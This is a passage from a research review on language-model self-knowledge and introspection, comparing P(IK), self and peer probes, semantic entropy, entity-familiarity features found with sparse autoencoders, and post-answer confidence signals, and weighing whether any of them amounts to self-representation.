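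For the three smaller models, the absolute and relative figures together imply AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.57 for the self-probes and about 0.48 to 0.56 for the best peer probes on these questions. So even the self-probes were barely better than guessing at which disagreements the target would get right. These AUROCs are averages over layers, including early layers that contribute little. With the best layer for each probe, the self-probe's lead on TriviaQA was 0.030 to 0.081 for the same three models, but its AUROC was still below 0.6.

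### Could the choice of questions create the advantage?

Questions on which models disagree are atypical because they tend to lie near the limit of what the models know. Hidden states on such questions might differ in a way that favours self-probes even without any privileged knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues reply that harder questions should hurt self-probes and peer probes about equally, but the peer probes' performance fell much more.

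This reply is not very convincing, because testing only on questions where A and B differ puts peer probes at a disadvantage. As in the example with 100 questions, any information about B's own knowledge then counts against a probe, so a larger drop for peer probes should be expected. But this explanation also assumes privileged knowledge, in B rather than A, because B's hidden states would have to contain information about B in particular.

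The maths results are better evidence that selecting questions on which two models disagree doesn't automatically give self-probes an advantage. Ashuach and colleagues selected MATH questions in the same way, with more than 2,500 for each pair of models, and found no such advantage. The GSM1K results are much less reliable because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems.

The layers at which the advantage appeared also support the paper's interpretation. On factual questions, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive at around layer 10 to 15, and grew from there. Early layers mostly represent the wording of the question. The later advantage may come from the model's attempt to retrieve a fact, since two models can store different facts. The difficulty of a maths problem may depend more on its structure, which any model can represent.

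Much of the prediction on ordinary test sets requires only a cruder signal, the subject of a question without what the question asks about it. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, put these into a sentence of the form "This text discusses...", and trained probes on the target's hidden states for that sentence. On the three factual collections, these probes kept between 54% and 75% of the amount by which the original probes' AUROC exceeded 0.5.

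### Predictors shared between models

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, concluded that a model has little or no special information about its own correctness. They fine-tuned models as predictors instead of fitting probes. In the version closest to P(IK), the predictor saw only the question, which came from a large set of multiple-choice exam questions called MMLU. These are the AUROCs for two large models:

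| Model used as the predictor | Predicting Qwen2.5 72B | Predicting Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Qwen predicted both itself and Llama better than Llama did. As in the 2022 experiment, only one of the two models predicted itself better than the other model did. The average self-advantage is again about 0.013. For two pairs of smaller models that Xiao and colleagues tested in the same way, it is 0.009 and 0.005. All three values are positive, but differences this small could be noise on a test of about 3,500 questions.

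These results don't contradict the findings on disagreements. Xiao and colleagues scored their predictors on all questions, and Ashuach and colleagues also found no consistent advantage when they scored theirs that way. MMLU also mixes factual and mathematical subjects, which might dilute an advantage limited to factual recall.

When the predictor also saw the target's answer, the stronger model was clearly better. Qwen predicted whether Llama's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 for Llama itself. This version resembles P(True), and a model that knows more about the subject should be better at judging answers. In a test of five models without any fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B was the best judge of every model's answers, though it judged its own less well than the others'.

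Xiao and colleagues also trained a single predictor, based on Qwen3 8B, on the records of eight models. On MMLU, its average AUROC was 0.866, compared with 0.825 for predictors each trained on one model's record. On Phi-3-mini, a model whose record it was not trained on, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record.

Those predictors could read the answers, so much of their success came from judging whether an answer was plausible. When they saw only the questions, the shared predictor's lead was about 2 percentage points of accuracy. That smaller lead is more relevant to P(IK), and it suggests other models' records help show which questions are difficult. For someone who wants a good error detector, collecting records from several models may be more useful than having each model predict its own errors.

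### How much the question reveals on its own

A much weaker model can predict another model's errors surprisingly well. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used an embedding model with only 22.7 million parameters, too small to store many facts, to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. On ParaRel, a collection of simple factual questions, the embedding model reached an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.888 for a probe on Llama's own hidden states.

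Llama's success on ParaRel varied greatly by domain, so recognising a question's domain was often enough to predict the result. Seo and colleagues then split the questions so that no test domain appeared in training. The embedding model's score fell to 0.576. The score of the probe on Llama's states also fell substantially, to 0.703, but its lead over the embedding model roughly doubled, from about 0.06 to 0.13.

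Seo and colleagues treat this lead as an estimate of the model's self-awareness, but it is probably an overestimate. A tiny embedding model may recognise that a question is about a scientist without being able to tell a famous scientist from an obscure one. Any model of Llama's size could make that distinction, which would also help predict other models' errors. This may partly explain why the comparisons with similar-sized models found a much smaller advantage.

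### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question also rules out difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The questions were artificial logic puzzles that gave facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. A probe averaged the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then.

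On the first set of puzzles, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. Those probabilities are a weak baseline because they don't account for how hard the puzzle is. The number of proof steps and the prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.686.

Kirin then tested 1,164 new puzzles against a better baseline, which added six facts about the puzzle to the token probabilities. One was which option was correct, which a real detector would not have. These are the AUROCs:

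| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and facts about the puzzle | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

Hidden states improved on the token probabilities by 0.153, but they added only 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109) once the baseline included the facts about the puzzle. Features of the puzzle can account for much of what the probe predicts. Kirin does not estimate how much of the hidden states' information is about difficulty, because two predictors can overlap without using the same information.

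Comparing right and wrong answers to the same puzzle gives a clearer result. In 73 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, the probe gave the right answer the better score 74% of the time (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Puzzle difficulty can't explain this, because both answers in a pair are to the same puzzle.

The probe's success still isn't good evidence of privileged knowledge, because other programs could make the same prediction from the text. A simple word-frequency classifier that read the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs. A fine-tuned DeBERTa model did about as well as the probe, at 72%. Most of the probe's success came from pairs in which the wrong answer reached its conclusion first. The opening of the reasoning may show that the model is rushing, and a reader can detect that as well as a probe can.

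The finding is also limited to one model and one kind of puzzle. The probe picked the right answer in 53% of pairs on school maths problems and in 57% on a related version of Ouro, and both intervals include chance.

P(IK) cannot pass this test because it is computed before the model answers, so it gives every answer to a question the same score. Kirin measured how one attempt is going. That is useful for deciding whether to continue the attempt, but it doesn't show that the model had any information about its chances of success before it started.

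### Whether P(IK) is self-knowledge

P(IK) is a prediction about a particular model, and the two-model experiment shows that it partly reflects that model's strengths. If "self-knowledge" means only that a model can learn to predict its own success, P(IK) qualifies. But the term usually suggests that the model has a source of information about itself that others lack. The evidence for such a source is weak and limited to factual recall.

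A high AUROC is not evidence that a model's own hidden states predict its errors better than another model's. Kadavath and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.864 for P(IK) on trivia with their largest model, but in their experiment with swapped records, using the other model as the predictor reduced AUROC by at most 0.026. A different model could achieve most of the score with the right training data.

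P(IK) rises when the prompt includes an article with the answer, but this doesn't show that a model's own hidden states predict its errors better than another model's. Any model that read the article could predict that another model given the same article would be more likely to answer correctly.

Detecting unanswerable questions is even weaker evidence of self-knowledge. Seo and colleagues point out that the labels in SelfAware, the collection of answerable and unanswerable questions, are the same for every model. A question such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" counts as unanswerable whatever the model knows about mountains. A probe can perfectly separate such questions from ordinary ones without using any information about the model.

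The probe results on disagreements may not apply to P(IK) either. Ashuach and colleagues fitted small classifiers to unchanged models, while P(IK) training changes the whole model, which might extract more information or might just learn the track record better. A direct test would repeat the swapped-record experiment with many pairs of models and score the predictors on disagreements, separately for facts and maths. It should also include larger models, since the largest model these studies tested on disagreements has 32 billion parameters.

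## Internal features that mark an entity as known or unknown

A probe can find information in a model's hidden states that the model never uses. To test whether a model uses a signal about its own knowledge, researchers change the signal and check whether the reply changes. They have tried this with signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and with a confidence signal that appears just after an answer.

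### Splitting a hidden state into features

A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and a single one of them rarely corresponds to a recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites the hidden state x as a sum of directions:

x ≈ b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + …

The offset b and the directions d_j are the same for every text, while the activations a_j vary. There are more directions than there are numbers in the hidden state. However, training penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the number of non-zero activations, so only a few directions are active at once. Researchers call each direction a feature and name it after the kind of text that activates it, so the names are interpretations.

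Steering a feature means adding a multiple of its direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

x_new = x + α d_j

If a feature marks names as unfamiliar and the model uses it to decide whether to answer, adding the feature's direction to the model's activations at a famous name should make the model more likely to decline. A large enough change to the activations in any direction can alter a reply, so a fair test also steers with random features.

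### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for features that mark an entity as known or unknown in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They had the models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

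They then scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known entities than on unknown ones, or the reverse. To avoid features that work only for, say, athletes, they chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest. A feature that scores 0.6 on all four types beats one that scores 0.9 on three and 0.2 on the fourth. The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one was active on the known entities "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the unknown "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

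Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, which was trained only to continue text, and tested them in the chat version, which was also trained to decline some questions. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, whatever the type of entity. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, but invented an answer when the known-entity feature was added. Adding the unknown-entity feature made it refuse a question about a famous player.

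The steering vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, so the near-total refusal may not reflect how the model normally works. A second intervention gives better evidence. It altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. This suggests that the model normally relies on that direction when it refuses. Steering had weaker effects on the larger Gemma model and on Llama.

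The features also affect recall. Attention heads are the model components that move information between tokens, and some of them carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced the weight even on known names, so the feature seems to interfere with retrieving a fact as well as with the decision to answer.

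The smaller Gemma model leaned towards "Yes" when asked directly whether it was sure it knew an entity, even for unknown ones. Steering shifted the reply only slightly in the expected direction. A signal can therefore have a large effect on a model's refusals but a small effect on its answers about what it knows.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that separate right answers from wrong ones when the model does answer. The best one in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model separated them with an AUROC of 0.732, measured before the answer began. It was also active on ordinary news text, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. It may represent missing information in general, not only information the model lacks.

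### A default refusal and what suppresses it

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how features of this kind interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a more interpretable network, with 30 million features, to imitate part of the model's computation. This let them trace which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt. Because the imitation is imperfect, they tested their explanations by changing the features in the original model.

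The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name the model has no information about. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant activated a group of "can't answer" features. "Unknown name" features, which seem to be active by default when a name appears, strengthened that group. Other features made naming a sport more likely, but the "can't answer" features outweighed them and the model replied with an apology. When the researchers gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "pickleball".

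When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and the model replied "Basketball". Recognising a name therefore turns off features that by default stop the model from answering.

The misfire came when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model gave a plausible guess, "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which is a famous paper from his field that he did not write. His name had activated several of the same "known" features as Jordan's, though less strongly, and they suppressed the refusal. The model declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who helped run the study.

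Interventions mostly supported this account:

- Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.
- Inhibiting them for Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".
- Inhibiting the "known" features substantially for Karpathy eventually produced a refusal.

However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those prompts. The Karpathy case shows that such a misfire can happen, but it can't be used to estimate what share of false answers misfires cause.

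The circuit is also less obviously useful for the rodeo question, which contains no person's name and only familiar words. Perhaps familiar topics suppress refusals as familiar names do, in which case the word "rodeo" could lead the model to guess. The "can't answer" features are also active when the assistant challenges the premise of a question, so they might overlap with what answerability probes detect.

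### A confidence signal after the answer

Entity features are active before the model answers, but a model can also evaluate an answer once it has written it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and rate its confidence in words such as "Likely". They found a confidence signal at the newline token immediately after the answer.

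Steering the hidden state at the newline raised or lowered the stated confidence, with the largest effect at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the rating had the largest effect at later layers, 30 to 35. This order suggests that the model evaluates the answer at the newline and retrieves the result when it has to state a rating.

The newline's hidden state might only describe the answer, so Kumaran and colleagues also swapped these states between questions. Inserting the state from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. Both effects were larger than the disruption caused by swapping states between answers with similar confidence.

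A follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tests whether the model uses the same signal to catch mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions and got 75.5% right. It then saw each question with its own answer, judged whether the answer was correct, and gave a second answer. It judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose to 79.2% on the second attempt.

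A probe on the newline's hidden state predicted whether the model would accept or reject its answer. The newline came before the request to check the answer, so the signal could not depend on that request. These are the AUROCs for predicting the model's verdict:

| Information used | All answers | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.665 | 0.530 |
| Stated confidence | 0.800 | 0.703 |
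| Both, plus whether the answer was right | 0.908 | 0.715 |
| Probe at the newline | 0.986 | 0.958 |

The third row covers only wrong answers, so they do not differ in correctness and the row uses only the other two measures.

The newline state contains almost all the information needed to predict which errors the model will reject, and token probabilities contain little of it. But the table shows how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, which is often wrong. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Gemma accepts 68% of errors, and even a perfect predictor of its verdict would miss them.

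### What the signal adds and whether the model uses it

The newline signal also improves prediction beyond P(IK), the share of the model's sampled answers that are right. Together, P(IK), token probabilities, stated confidence and the verdict predicted with an AUROC of 0.919 whether the model would change its answer. Adding the newline probe raised the AUROC to 0.958. Some gain is expected, because P(IK) doesn't depend on which answer the model gave.

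As further evidence that the two signals are separate, the study reports that the probe for the verdict and a probe for P(IK) use almost perpendicular directions (cosine similarity 0.007). This evidence is less convincing, because two probes can evidently point in very different directions and still pick up much of the same information. In the same study, a probe trained on MNLI, a task about whether one statement follows from another, was nearly perpendicular to the trivia probe (cosine 0.13) but still predicted the verdicts on trivia with an AUROC of 0.934.

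*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* claims that the newline state indicates which errors the model can fix. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. The probe predicted which ones only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.614, while the other measures did no better than chance. The AUROC rose to between 0.81 and 0.86 when another model had supplied the wrong answers, but Gemma had already answered most of those questions correctly itself, so the probe might have been detecting which questions Gemma knew.

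The check does respond to how plausible a supplied answer is. On one set of questions, Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers from the other model, 11% of clearly wrong ones and 2% of answers on an unrelated subject. Kadavath and colleagues also found, using P(True), that a model's own errors are the hardest for it to catch.

To test whether the signal has any effect, the researchers replaced the vectors for the answer's tokens with averages, which removed the information the model needed to judge the answer. They measured its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with d′, which is 0 when a model accepts both equally often. The replacement lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring only the newline's original hidden state, at layer 30, raised it to 0.89.

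The newline state is therefore enough to recover most of the ability, but the model doesn't need it. Replacing only that state with an average had almost no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer contains much of the same information. At layer 27, replacing the last answer token's state with an average lowered d′ to 0.82, and replacing both states lowered it to 0.31.

Probes could also predict the verdict from some later tokens in the prompt, but restoring the hidden states of two of these tokens had no detectable effect on the model's judgement. The main results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B.

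### Familiarity, recall and truth

Signals that influence a model's reply may not track whether the answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, even when what it recalls is wrong. A model that links Barack Obama with Chicago can use that link to complete a sentence about where he studied, but it can also use it to say, wrongly, that he was born there. By contrast, if the model has no information about Brenda Johnston, it may guess that she was born in Portland.

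They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences and divided the errors by how much each depended on the name. To measure this, they blocked the model's attention to the name and recorded how far its output probabilities shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, the error counted as a wrong association. Llama made 1,406 errors of this kind and 7,381 others. These are its AUROCs for separating each kind from correct answers:

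| Detector | Wrong associations | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the name | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probes detected other errors well, but so did page views, which use no information from inside the model. Much of the probes' signal could therefore reflect how familiar the name is. Detectors based on answer consistency also had difficulty with wrong associations, which resemble the confidently wrong answers that semantic entropy misses.

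Training the model to refuse had the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to the other errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of questions that had led to wrong associations, about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had answered correctly. Training it directly on questions that had led to wrong associations raised the refusal rate for such questions only to 33%.

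Wrong associations made up 29% of Llama's errors for the most viewed names, compared with about 1% for the least viewed. A test of mostly obscure names would therefore overstate how well a familiarity signal protects users who ask about well-known people.

The researchers' definition explains some of the resemblance, because they counted an error as a wrong association only if it depended on the name at least as strongly as a typical correct answer did. But they found similar patterns when they disturbed other parts of the computation, so the definition can't explain all of it. Ashuach and colleagues describe the two kinds of state as indistinguishable. That overstates the result, because an AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance. A recall signal would also fit the small advantage for factual questions in cross-model tests.

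The confidence signal at the newline might be better at detecting wrong associations, because it comes after the answer and can reflect how well the answer fits the question. Neither study tests this. Gemma accepts most of its own errors, which suggests that the signal would still miss many of them.

Even a perfect signal of whether a name is familiar would not show whether the model knows the fact being asked about. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got two facts about it right, so the model could be wrong about all the others. They also read the features at the last token of the name. A model processes text in order, so the hidden state at "Jordan" is the same whether a prompt that begins "Michael Jordan" goes on to ask about his birthplace or his shoe size. An online forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, describes a case in which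 the model recognised an entity but had the fact wrong. In Arabic, Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering the entity features still worked.

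## Which of the methods involve the model representing itself

Gemma's features for known and unknown names affect whether it answers, but it is less clear what they represent. A feature that is active on "Michael Joordan" might represent that the model has nothing stored under this name, or it might equally represent that the name doesn't belong to anyone famous. Both interpretations predict the same refusals. The other methods have the same ambiguity, and a high AUROC doesn't resolve it.

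### Three conditions

The weakest requirement for self-representation is that some internal state of the model correlates with its reliability. A stronger requirement is that the model uses this state to control its answer, for example by declining to give one. The strongest is that the state represents the model's own condition, rather than a feature of the question that tends to occur with that condition.

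The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room warms and switches the heating off, so its shape both correlates with temperature and controls the heating. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that calling such a strip a representation adds little unless the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. In their similar example for language models, tampering with a hidden state makes the vector longer, and a feature that detects long vectors raises the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered". The sentence would be accurate and caused by the tampering, but a simple detector would fully explain it. A feature that detects rare names and raises the probability of "I don't know" could work in the same way.

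Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that a state is about the model's own processing. The state should generalise as widely as its supposed content does. Other parts of the model should use it as information about that processing, for instance to hedge. It should also follow its supposed content, rather than the cue that usually accompanies that content, when one changes without the other.

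If the known-name features are supposed to represent "I know the answer", they do badly on the last test. Andrej Karpathy's name was familiar to the model, but it didn't know a paper he had written, and the features responded to the familiar name. They could still represent something narrower, such as "I have often seen this name", which would be a fact about the model but not the one a user needs.

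### The methods compared

The table applies the three conditions to six methods and shows where the monitoring happens.

| Method | Where the monitoring happens | Correlates with the model's reliability? | Does the model use it to control its answer? | Is it about the model's own condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Outside program | Yes, except for consistent errors | No, unless the software passes the result back | No state in the model needs to stand for the score |
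| P(True) with samples shown | The model, reading samples that software supplies | Usually, but results vary widely | It judges the answer, but need not change it | Doubtful, since it concerns the truth of a proposed answer |
| P(IK) | An output added to the model | Yes, best near the training data | Not by itself | Unproven, though a small part is specific to the model |
| Semantic entropy probe | Attached reader | Yes, except for consistent errors | No evidence from the probe | Unproven |
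| Trained "I don't know" replies | The model | Yes, unevenly | Yes, but it is unclear which internal state produces the reply | Unproven, since unusual wording could trigger it |
| Known-entity features | The model | Partly, through the familiarity of names | Yes, as steering showed | Doubtful, since they follow the name and not the fact |

Semantic entropy is the simplest case. Farquhar and colleagues write that its success suggests language models are even better at "knowing what they don't know" than Kadavath and colleagues had argued, but that the models don't know that they know it. This is an unusual use of "know". Someone who collects the answers can treat variation among them as evidence of ignorance, but each answer comes from a separate run that has no access to the others.

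Semantic entropy probes can predict from the model's hidden state at the end of the question whether its answers will vary, so a single run already contains some of the information that repeated sampling provides. However, the attached probe makes the prediction, not the model.

In P(True), the model itself compares the samples. But the prompt presents them as "brainstormed ideas", and the model's task is to say whether, for example, James Monroe was the third president. It could do that equally well if the ideas came from another model or from a classroom.

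P(IK) seems the most clearly about the model itself, but only software reads the number; the model doesn't use it. A trained "I don't know" controls the reply only because it is the reply. It is unclear whether training made that reply depend on missing knowledge or on odd wording in the question.

### Guessing the temperature

Researchers disagree about how much a self-report must involve to count as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a deliberately light definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and if a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

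The first example fails because Gemini described doing something it cannot do. When asked for a short poem about elephants and a description of how it wrote the poem, Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. It most likely made this claim because human writers say such things.

Comșa and Shanahan's second example concerns the sampling temperature. When they asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about relentless hordes and quivering scents, and answered "HIGH". They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the report.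 They offer it as an illustration and didn't measure how often such reports are right.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can report a fever accurately, and the fever caused the report, but reading a thermometer isn't introspection. Their own definition requires a process that gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge.

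One study tested four GPT and Gemini models at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, asking each for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Whatever the real setting, every model nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a crazy sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence.

In a second study, Song and colleagues gave the sentences from the lowest and highest temperatures to all four models. Models were no better at judging the temperature of their own sentences than other models were, and neither did better than chance. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models judging their own sentences, because they had to reason at the temperature under test, while the other models ran at temperature 0.

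Temperature is also poorly suited to testing whether a model has access to its internal states. The software applies it after the model has computed its scores for the next token, so no hidden state contains the setting. At most, a model could detect that the text so far includes tokens to which it had given low probability. Uncertainty about the rodeo question, by contrast, arises from the model's own computation. The experiment is good evidence that a causal link can be too weak to count as introspection, but it provides little evidence about whether models have access to their own uncertainty.

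### The case that sampling needs no self-representation

Semantic entropy can be computed without the model representing itself, because the calculation needs only the sampled answers. Someone with a printout of the ten answers to the rodeo question could group them and get the same score as the original software, 1.03 nats, even if the model had been deleted. Similarly, a teacher who asks a pupil the same question ten times can detect guessing even if the pupil doesn't know that the answers differ.

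Discrete semantic entropy also fails stricter definitions of introspection. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, say that a model has strict privileged access to a quantity only if an observer who sees nothing but its input and output texts can't reliably recover that quantity. Discrete semantic entropy is a function of the output texts, so such an observer can calculate it. The internality criterion in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar effect, since it excludes cases in which a model infers its state purely by reading its own outputs.

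Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* gives a philosophical reason for such rules. A person who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder whether the hunger is their own or someone else's. But a model that judges a temperature from a piece of text can sensibly wonder whose temperature it is, because the text could have come from any model. Similarly, ten printed answers might show that somebody doesn't know the name of the state without showing who that is.

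Under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, repeated sampling would count as introspection in one case. They suggest that a model could generate several answers behind the scenes, measure their similarity, perhaps by running a short program, and report its uncertainty. The mathematics would be the same as in an ordinary sampling check, but a single system would produce the samples, draw the conclusion and act on it.

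Whether that system also represents itself depends on whether it uses the samples as evidence about itself. A simple test would give it answers from a much weaker model, labelled as another model's. If it uses samples as evidence about itself, its confidence should fall when its own answers vary widely, and should change differently when the weaker model's answers do. If its confidence changed identically in both cases, it would be applying a statistical rule to the answers without taking their source into account.

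The argument about the deleted model shows only that computing the score doesn't require self-representation. A model whose answers vary across samples may still represent itself.

### The case that trained self-assessment is self-representation

Whether a trained self-assessment is correct depends on what one particular model knows. If model A knows about opera and model B doesn't, the correct P(IK) for a question about *Tosca* is high for A and low for B. The scores in the two-model experiment by Kadavath and colleagues differed in this way, but only slightly.

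Training strengthens the case that P(IK) involves the model representing itself. Singh and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about what determines the content of a representation, and that one candidate is its function. Training adjusted the output for P(IK) until it matched this model's success rate, so on a functional account the output represents that success rate, much as a fuel gauge represents the fuel in its own car even when the gauge is inaccurate.

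The same argument also applies to models trained to predict other models. Researchers have trained model B on model A's record. B's output then has the function of matching A's success, and its content depends on which model it is meant to predict, but nobody would call it B's representation of itself. A's prediction about A might be the same kind of representation, except that the predictor and the target happen to be the same model. Similarly, a patient who reads her own medical chart without noticing the name on it learns something about herself without learning that it is about her.

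Evidence that a model has better access to its own states than other models do would help to show which methods involve self-representation. That evidence is thin, since self-probes closed only about 5% of the gap between the best peer probe and a perfect score, and only on factual questions where models disagreed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), however, reports evidence that trained explanations use a model's privileged access to its own mechanisms. In response to this line of work, Singh and colleagues argue that such an advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already computes in its own format, while another model would first have to learn to translate it.

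A model could predict its own behaviour better than another model can without representing itself. It might simply begin to produce the behaviour and base its prediction on the result. For P(IK), the network would start to retrieve the name of the state with the rodeo hall of fame, and the added output would measure how strongly the network favours one name. Another model couldn't copy that exactly, because it stores different facts. But as Singh and colleagues argue about self-simulation in general, the process needs only the ordinary computation of an answer, not a further state that represents that computation.

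A trained prediction could also be a stored record of past performance. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that shows how hard this is to rule out. Plunkett and colleagues trained two GPT-4o models to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each with randomly assigned preferences about five features of, say, a refrigerator. The examples never stated those preferences, but the models could still report how heavily they weighted each feature. Their reports had a correlation of about 0.5 with their actual choices, and further training raised it to about 0.75. The models might have been monitoring their choices, but the training might equally have given them stored facts about their preferences.

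An experimenter could test whether P(IK) tracks what a model currently knows by removing one fact from a trained model and leaving the rest alone. The question's wording and general obscurity would stay the same, and the model's past answers would still suggest that it knew the answer. If P(IK) fell without any retraining of its output, it would be tracking the model's current knowledge. That still wouldn't show that the model represents this knowledge as its own.

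### The sceptical case

A sceptic can accept every AUROC reported for these methods and still deny that any of them involves the model representing itself. P(IK) and semantic entropy both depend on how the same set of possible answers divides. To the sceptic, they are just two ways of tracking that division, one of which happens to be computed by the model itself.

Several results suggest that seemingly introspective tasks have simpler solutions. In one task, models had to predict whether a stored fact (that Paris is the capital of France) or a contradictory claim in the prompt (that Rome is) was stronger in their own hidden states. Singh and colleagues trained probes that saw only the initial vectors for two names, such as France and Rome, before the model processed them in context. For Llama 3 70B, these probes predicted the strength of the stored fact with an accuracy of 0.50, compared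 with 0.46 for the model itself. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes were picking up simple properties such as how common a name is.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which researchers add a vector for a concept to a model's hidden states and ask the model whether it detects an injected "thought". Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected some of these injections and raised very few false alarms on normal trials. Singh and colleagues then added trials that left the hidden states normal but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Both models often reported an injected thought on these trials too, and they still failed to tell the two cases apart when they could also choose "manipulation of the text" as an answer. Their reports are as consistent with noticing something unusual as with detecting a change to their internal states. A model that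 says "I don't know" might likewise be responding to an unusual question.

Models have also shown little ability to control their internal states. Aoki and colleagues had four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score that, unknown to the models, came from a probe on their hidden states. Some settings showed statistically significant effects, but these were small and inconsistent across models and datasets. A model could still use its internal states without being able to control them, just as a person can act on hunger without being able to adjust it at will.

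Another kind of test changes whom the question is about. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight models to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. The ratings changed little when the question was about the user instead, which would be unexpected if they measured the model's own state. Asking for a rating also shifted the probed state it was meant to measure, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much.

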